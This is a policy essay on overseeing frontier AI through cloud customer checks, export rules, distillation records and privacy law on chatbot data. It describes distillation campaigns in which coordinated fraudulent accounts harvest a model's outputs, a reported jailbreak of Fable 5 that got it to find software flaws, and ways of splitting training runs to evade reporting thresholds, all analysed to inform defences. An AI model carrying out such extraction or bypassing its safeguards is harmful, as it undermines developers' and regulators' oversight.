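BIS had not decided exactly which models would count and planned to publish technical conditions later. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. This is a fair reading, because the listed abilities included social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and any capable chatbot can draft a convincing fraudulent email. In practice, a compute threshold would probably have decided which training runs providers had to report.

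The rule would also have let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or of customers in a country where many people did so. The Secretary would have had to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. Each measure would have lasted up to a year unless renewed.

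The draft was inconsistent about when a ban would start. One clause imposed it as soon as the Secretary issued a decision, while another gave providers at least 180 days to act. Six months is far too long whether the target is a hacker, who can change servers in minutes, or a developer, who could finish a 90-day training run and download the model before its provider had to close the account.

### Cost and lost customers

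BIS estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It assumed 25 affected companies for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, which included every telecommunications reseller in the country.

Even the high figure may be too low for the biggest companies. BIS assumed that checking a new foreign account would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. A company that opened a million a year would spend $39 million on checks unless it automated them. BIS also allowed 20 minutes for a report on an AI training run, which is implausibly short for a document covering the customer's security practices and four years of incidents. But there would have been few of these reports, so most of the estimated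 cost came from checks on ordinary customers.

When BIS first asked for comments in 2021, companies warned that compliance would be expensive. In response, BIS let each provider design a programme suited to its size and risks, and planned to give providers about a year to comply. Providers with good systems for preventing abuse could also get an exemption from the identity programme, but not from the AI reports.

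Other commenters feared that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to providers abroad. BIS replied that it had drawn on the Treasury's sanctions procedures and tried to minimise costs to American businesses, and the draft required the Secretary to weigh competitive harm among other factors. That is a reasonable answer for bans, which would presumably be rare, but it does not address routine checks. A German manufacturer with nothing to hide might still choose a German provider to avoid handing over its owners' details and login records. BIS did not include lost sales in its cost estimate.

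The risk of losing customers is smaller for large AI orders, because far fewer foreign companies can supply 32,000 leading chips than can supply a small server. A rule covering only those orders would have avoided most of the cost.

The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, also wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers certified about their AI models (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). Since providers usually cannot inspect the work, they need some protection when a customer deceives them. But a developer trying to hide a training run would readily sign a false certificate. A better rule would let a provider rely on the certificate unless the customer's chip-hours, cluster or ownership contradicted it.

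### The rule's status in 2026

BIS appears never to have finalized its proposed rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. American cloud providers are therefore not required to follow any of it.

The reports on AI training runs and the duties on resellers lost their mandate when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks and the power to ban accounts came from Trump's 2021 order, which he did not revoke with Biden's. BIS could probably finish the rules on identity checks and bans without a new order, but they would help mainly against hackers. BIS would need a new mandate or another legal basis to restore the reports on training runs.

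### A narrower scheme, modelled on banking

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, three months before BIS published its own. They wanted a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that required close checks on very few customers. The threshold would start at about the compute used to train GPT-4, and the government would review it regularly.

A provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue internal warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. At the threshold, it would cut off any customer whose checks, covering the company's directors, owners and intended use of the chips, were incomplete. The provider would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as companies on sanctions lists or with unexplained funding. A request for much more computing power than the leading models had needed could also trigger a report.

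The model for this was banking regulation. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity to a unit of the Treasury. Egan and Heim also took warnings from the history of these rules. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers learned to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000 by splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring.

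Such a system can also become expensive, as it has in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme would cost far less because it would involve a handful of providers and customers who already spend tens of millions of dollars on chips.

The comparison with money laundering is weakest on what counts as suspicious. Money laundering is a crime with familiar patterns, such as money passing quickly through several accounts for no business reason, whereas training a large model is legal and a dangerous run can produce the same bill as a harmless one. A provider would have to judge customers mostly by who they are and where their money comes from, so honest companies with links to China would look riskier than an American company with reckless plans.

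Timing matters more for compute than for money. A bank can freeze funds that are still in an account, but once a developer has downloaded its finished model and closed its account, the compute provider cannot get the model back. A provider that acts during training can stop the run immediately.

Banks can also draw on institutions that compute providers lack. Egan and Heim mention a network of 166 national financial intelligence units that exchange information, and note that nobody has an established role in policing access to cloud computing. A large company can hardly operate without a bank, but it can buy its own chips instead of renting from a cloud provider.

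### Splitting a run among four providers

Structuring has an obvious equivalent in AI. Suppose a customer wants to hide a run of 10^26 operations and divides it equally among four providers. Each one sees

10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 operations,

a quarter of the threshold and only half the level of Egan and Heim's first warning. With two providers, each would see 5 × 10^25 and issue the 50% warning. Three are enough to avoid it.

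The customer could use all four providers at once, with about 8,000 chips at each for 90 days. This is difficult because connections between different companies' data centres are much slower than connections within a single data centre. Developers can exchange data between sites less often during training, but they may lose some efficiency.

Using the providers in turn would be easier. The customer would do a quarter of the training with the first provider, copy a snapshot of the model to the second, and continue there. Even a ten-terabyte snapshot would take only a little over two hours to copy at 10 gigabits a second. But each provider would see 32,000 chips working together for about 23 days. A rule based only on total operations would miss this customer, but adding a requirement to check unusually large clusters would fix that.

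Lowering the threshold for identity checks would help in both cases. If it were 10^25 operations, all four providers would have to check the customer's identity, and the customer would need at least 11 providers to stay below the threshold. More legitimate customers would have to identify themselves, but even 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at the assumed price, so the burden would fall on large buyers and be small for them.

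Identity checks alone would not show that the four orders belong together; somebody would also have to compare them. Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Antitrust law may limit such exchanges between competitors. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but details of customers' orders are more commercially sensitive. The providers could instead report orders above 10^25 to BIS, which would add them up so that the companies need not share anything with one another.

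The 2024 proposal did not solve this problem. A provider would have had to report its quarter if it knew that the quarter belonged to a larger run, because the transaction could result in a covered model. Otherwise it would have had no reason to report, and the proposal did not require providers to compare customers.

### Shell companies, resellers and private clusters

Adding up orders works only if the same customer appears each time. A developer could set up four companies with different names and directors, and have each rent from one provider. Checks on owners are meant to expose this, but the 25% threshold can be evaded. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none is a beneficial owner by shareholding, so the provider has to work out who has substantial control.

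Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would reduce the problem. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the kind a developer would most likely use to appear American. Payment and login records may now be better evidence. If all four companies pay from related accounts and their engineers log in from the same office, they probably have the same owner. But each provider has only its own customer's records, so somebody still has to combine them.

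A provider may not know who is using its computing power if it rents to a reseller, such as one in Dubai with a single large account. The 2024 proposal would have required the reseller to check and report its customers, which would help if the reseller was careless but not if it was dishonest. BIS also excluded American companies' foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a provider, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order. The rule therefore might not have covered a subsidiary renting out its own machines abroad, and it would not have covered a wholly foreign provider.

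No cloud rule covers a developer that trains on its own chips, and the duty to report very large clusters ended when Biden's order was revoked. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies keep similar records of their own computing use, and accept that the government would probably need new authority to require this. The gap matters more for a developer that has quietly bought enough chips for a large training run than for companies such as Google and Meta, which regulators can already identify.

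| Gap | Most useful fix | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run split among providers | Checks from 10^25 operations; BIS adds up large orders | Different names hide the connection |
| Shell companies | Checks on owners; comparison of payment and login records | Hidden control and owners below 25% |
| Foreign resellers | Resellers identify and report their customers | Dishonest resellers |
| Foreign providers | Similar rules in allied countries; conditions on chip exports | Providers using chips outside American control |
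| Developers' own clusters | Registration of large clusters; records of internal use | Needs new legal authority |

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A bill introduced in the House in July 2023 would have prohibited helping anyone in China or Macau use these chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the United States cannot recall an exported chip. Later bills, such as the Remote Access Security Act, proposed extending export controls to remote use. These bills covered permission to use chips and did not propose a register of customers.

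The administration acted through regulation instead. BIS (2026) released an interim rule on 15 November to stop companies avoiding the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak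 speed, these would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than a reporting rule for frontier training would.

This is a licensing rule, but a data centre operator will find it hard to comply without detailed customer records. It needs to know where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how much computing power they use. It also has to keep these records current, because the licence requirement applies if an operator starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

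The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two connected sites. A customer might still avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Shell companies are also a problem, because an operator has to trace a tenant in Singapore back to a parent in Shanghai before it knows the rule applies.

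BIS will probably learn some customers' names from licence applications, and chip sellers have a new reason to ask data centres about their tenants. But an operator that keeps its Chinese customers below the limit needs no licence under this part of the rule, which does not apply at all to an operator that serves only American or European developers, however large their training runs are.

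## Records of who uses the models

A foreign company can distill an American frontier model by opening accounts, sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. It can do this without renting American chips, so chip exporters don't see it, but the model's developer has records of the accounts, payments and questions.

### What a developer can see

When a customer opens an account, the developer records a name (possibly false), an email address and a means of payment. For each request, it then records the prompt, the answer and metadata, such as the time and the internet address the request came from. The developer can usually tell which city a request came from and which card paid for it, but not the citizenship of the person typing.

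A developer knows less about who uses its models when people reach them through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds, and thousands of firms build products on the models. In these cases, Anthropic may know only which firm pays, not which of its employees or customers use the models.

Developers don't keep all customer data indefinitely. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Some copying campaigns also last longer than 30 days. If one ran for 45 days and the developer noticed it only at the end, the first two weeks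 of prompts could already have been deleted.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

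### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through proxy services that resell access.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Grounds for attribution |
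|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

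Anthropic also used internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a normal number for a programmer who uses Claude every day. A usage limit on each account would therefore have caught little unless it was low enough to restrict ordinary customers too.

MiniMax is the most interesting case for a government because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. An official who received the records at that point would have learned that a new Chinese model was coming and that its makers cared most about coding and tool use, but not how much computing power MiniMax had or how good the model would be. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Honest customers also switch quickly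 to a better model, which weakens this evidence.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but its requests were informative. Its accounts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which makes Claude a judge for training another model by reinforcement learning. They also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic inferred from the prompts that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, which is plausible but still a guess.

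A match between metadata and a named researcher is strong evidence of who sent particular requests, but weaker evidence that all 3.4 million exchanges in Moonshot's case came from the same company. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some people behind the "fraudulent" accounts may just have wanted a chatbot that they could not buy in their own country.

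Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not publish the logs. It also has a stake in the matter, because the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. None of this makes the account false, and the details are specific enough for a government with access to the logs to check, though outside readers can't.

### What companies told officials

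Anthropic shared "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It did not name the authorities or list the indicators. In computer security, "technical indicators" normally means data such as internet addresses and account identifiers, rather than whole conversations. Such data helps others recognise the same actor.

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. According to a news story carried by the exchange operator Euronext, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day over that period. The Next Web's *Anthropic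 accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that White House officials heard the same accusation.

The letter arrived before a scheduled hearing on AI, and Anthropic wanted help. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic had therefore documented conduct that broke its terms of service but no obvious Commerce Department rule.

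Officials had relied on companies' account records before. In April 2025, American industry leaders told a House committee investigating DeepSeek that the company's employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, according to CyberScoop. By early 2026, the companies were describing much larger operations, though not all were as large as Anthropic's. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

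The government also planned to share information with developers. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He planned to tell American developers about such attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Intelligence agencies may know who controls a proxy service even when a developer sees only its traffic. Kratsios also doubted that distilled abilities would last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

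### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

The US government made its fullest public accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in which the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the companies in Anthropic's February account. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

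They advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, and accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also wanted model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records. Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them, so each provider sees only a fraction of the requests. Cloud providers have the same problem when a training run is split among several of them.

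Another recommendation was to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected, such as a hospital whose account resembles a distiller's, could get slightly worse answers without ever finding out.

In the advisory, the agencies list the American models each company allegedly copied but do not explain how they know, and some of the details conflict. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and those two American models came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the period they give would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without a fraudulent account because OpenAI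 published the model's weights for anyone to download.

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. User records alone cannot establish that. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The total would be

150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens,

whereas DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion, about ten thousand times as many. A small number of excellent answers can improve a model a great deal in post-training, so the comparison doesn't refute the agencies. To show how much distillation contributed, though, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the copied answers, or obtain the Chinese companies' own training records.

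### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a roughly 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), lists "potential for unauthorized distillation" among the subjects of the investigation.

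The committees' best evidence is about companies' adoption of Chinese models. They obtained documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These can show which Chinese models the companies used and why, but not who was behind the fake accounts at Anthropic.

The chairmen relied on others for their information about distillation, including classified briefings, conversations with frontier developers and the September advisory. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner credit the finding about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to "federal investigations". The advisory, the House report and the companies' own statements therefore probably rest partly on the same records, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

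The chairmen's third finding, that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, goes further than those records. Account records can show that a company collected answers, and perhaps that it planned to train on them, but the effect on the finished model has to be inferred. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from two chairmen. The longest group is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", and another calls for imposing costs on illicit extraction. The case for sharing is good, because no single developer can see all of a campaign that runs through several of them. But the chairmen cannot require a company to share anything, and a useful system would have to specify which office receives the records and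 whether they may include customers' prompts.

Several of the chairmen's other recommendations would give officials records of which American firms run Chinese models, but not of who is copying American models. They include an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the models inside a product) and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The foreword also includes an example of how foreign development can be followed without user records. In September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can test such a model once its weights are public, but account records can give earlier notice. According to the agencies, Z.AI had already collected billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output by mid-2026.

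### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both.

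The trigger seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. According to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that its chief executive had declined. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It later tested weaker models, including older ones of its own, and found they could identify the same flaws.

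The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter's legal basis and found that it poorly matched the restriction. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

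The restriction allowed only United States citizens and permanent residents to use the models. It barred foreigners in the country on work visas, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. Under its regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology or its source code. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

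Commerce's best reply is based on distillation. If a user can extract a model's abilities by asking enough questions, access might amount to a release, and Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese laboratories support the premise. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, but a court might see 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks as evidence that extraction is more than a theoretical possibility. A company called Legion Legaltech filed a suit against the restriction on 23 June.

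Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This arrangement was much easier to administer because Anthropic only had to know which organisation held an account. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after BIS had evaluated what it called "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

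By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and "misuse patterns", and to show them its threat reports before publication, although the order had not demanded any user records. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter tied the end of the restrictions to commitments of this kind.

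The agencies write in the September advisory that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model. If they are right, the restriction did not keep Fable 5 away from Chinese developers for long. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot presumably collected the data in the three days before the order or after the relaunch.

### Identity checks

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded from the episode that AI companies and their customers should consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Developers had already begun to check identities, but for other reasons.

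Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also vets anyone who wants a version of its models with looser safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some future models, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

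A limit like OpenAI's makes copying more expensive, because someone who wanted 25,000 separately verified accounts for a 45-day campaign would need 25,000 documents. But the check proves only who opened the account. The agencies describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and a proxy service could pay real people to verify accounts and hand over the passwords.

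Most such checks would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June either. A driving licence does not establish citizenship, and the holder of a foreign passport may be a permanent resident of the United States, whom the order allowed to use the models. Anthropic would have needed an American passport, a green card or something equivalent from every user, including each employee of each business customer. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean building one of the world's largest collections of citizenship records.

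In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a broader shift from controlling models to controlling who may use them. As gatekeepers, companies have to monitor users and judge their intentions, and their commercial interests may not match the government's.

### Choosing to report a user, and having to

Nearly everything officials are publicly known to have learned from developers about distillation came from voluntary reports. No American reporting law now in force clearly requires such reports. California's SB 53, for example, covers the theft of a model's weights if someone is hurt, but distillation doesn't involve taking the weights.

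A company that reports voluntarily decides which users to mention, what evidence to include and when to report. It can act on a pattern that no official would have known to look for, as Anthropic did with MiniMax, but it can also leave things out. Anthropic clearly has much more reason to expose a rival that copies its model than a large customer whose requests look odd.

When a government demands records, an official makes those choices, within legal limits on what a developer may disclose. The official can also ask about the large customer. But a narrow demand requires a lead, such as a name, a payment card or an internet address, and often only the developer can supply one. Without one, the official can only make a broad demand, which covers many more people. If an agency had asked for every record from the proxy network with 20,000 accounts, it would have received the distillers' prompts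 and the unrelated customers' requests that hid them.

Anthropic's promise to report "misuse patterns" was not entirely voluntary, because the company made it while asking Commerce to lift a restriction. Anthropic still decides which patterns are significant, and the promise does not specify whether a notice will include the names on the accounts.

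## Privacy law and ways to share less data

American law protects what a customer types into a chatbot more strongly than the name on the customer's account. Investigators usually get a warrant from a judge before they read conversations, but they can often get a name and payment details with a subpoena, a written demand that no judge has to approve first. European law protects both kinds of data and restricts sending either to a foreign authority. Most of the American cases concern crime or private lawsuits, so how these rules apply to overseeing frontier models is partly uncertain.

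### The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user

In 2025 a federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting undercover with the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The agent knew the administrator only by a username, but the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of the exchanges, including a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek.

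In September, prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account. They identified it by that prompt, an approximate date of 18 April and the text of ChatGPT's answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). OpenAI had to supply the user's names, login details, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for April. The warrant also covered the user's other conversations and payment data, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

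The prompts were unrelated to the crime and served only to identify one account among hundreds of millions. Pfefferkorn, a surveillance scholar at Stanford, thought the warrant was properly limited because almost no one else could have sent the same prompt and received the same long answers.

### When the Constitution requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Officials usually conduct a search, in the legal sense, when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. They generally need a warrant to do this, and a judge may issue one only after finding a fair probability that the search will produce evidence. The warrant must specify what the officials may search.

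For decades, the third-party doctrine excluded records that a person had given to a company from Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because the customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. The Court ruled the same way on dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If judges applied this reasoning to everything a company stores, chatbot conversations would have no constitutional protection.

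The U.S. Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant for a week of location records from a mobile phone company. Its latest ruling on the doctrine, *Chatrie v. United States*, came on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The government argued that no warrant was necessary because users had chosen to switch on the location service and the police had looked at only about two hours of data.

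Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed, and five of them joined the main opinion. They reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people do not really "share" data with Google by using an ordinary feature of a phone. They also compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that "a user reasonably views as his own", even when they are stored on a company's servers.

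Chatbot conversations fit that description well. Users write half of each conversation and can return to it later, and it may reveal more about them than a map of their movements. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) note that the decision never mentions AI but weakens the government's best argument, which is that people give up their privacy when they type into a company's system. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a conference panel also argued that police generally need a warrant for chats.

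Some decisions go the other way. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon recounts. In a copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein reasoned that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to the National Law Review. The Supreme Court's reasoning is also inconsistent, according to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, because telephones and bank accounts were indispensable too, and their users did not freely choose to share data either. A lower court that dislikes *Chatrie* could use this inconsistency to limit the decision to location data.

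Names and billing records have weaker Fourth Amendment protection. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. An invoice for chip-hours is much more like a bank record than a diary. In 1974 the Court also rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a law requiring them to report large cash transactions, so a narrow duty on cloud providers to report very large orders would probably survive a similar challenge.

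Companies have some constitutional protection for their own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels could be penalized for refusing without first getting a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials inspect an AI developer's customer list at any time would have the same defect, which Congress could fix by letting the developer contest a demand before facing a penalty.

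### Content and account records

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution would not protect data stored on other people's computers. The Act restricts what communications and computing services may disclose and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure.

| Information | Examples | Usual legal demand |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details | Name, address, session times, internet address, means of payment | Subpoena |
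| Other records about the customer | Detailed logs of use, without the messages | Court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| Content | Messages, files | Warrant, in practice |

The Stored Communications Act still lets the government demand some content without a warrant, including some messages more than 180 days old. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing these exceptions with a single warrant rule. Since 2010, when a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored email, large technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant even where the Act doesn't require one. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content to American police only for a "valid warrant or equivalent". xAI's policy is worded more loosely and also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

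Developers have volunteered most of what officials know about their users, so the limits on voluntary disclosure matter more for oversight than the rules on compelled disclosure. A company covered by the Act may give account records without content to another company, but it may give them to a government agency only if an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, or the need to protect the company's own rights or property.

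Anthropic could probably rely on the property exception when it reported the accounts it suspected of distillation. Its promise to notify officials of "misuse patterns" is harder to fit within an exception. If a customer used Claude to defraud strangers, and the fraud endangered neither anyone's life nor Anthropic's own property, the company might have to describe the method without identifying the customer.

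### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act applies to services that let users send or receive electronic communications and to services that offer the public computer storage or processing. Congress had email and rented mainframes in mind, so it is debatable whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) sets out the case for applying the Act to chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. A prompt is very similar to a query, and the model's answer also conveys the substance of the exchange. The Homeland Security agent in the ChatGPT case cited the Act's warrant provisions, which suggests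 that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form.

The details of the service could weaken this argument. For storage and processing services, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2702* of the U.S. Code protects content that the company holds "solely" to provide those services, if the company has no permission to use it for anything else. A developer that trains new models on its customers' conversations may not meet that condition. The same developer could meet it for business customers whose contracts forbid such training, so two people who type the same words into the same model might have different protection.

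On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Survivors of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company. OpenAI wanted the court to keep the shooter's conversations secret, but Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

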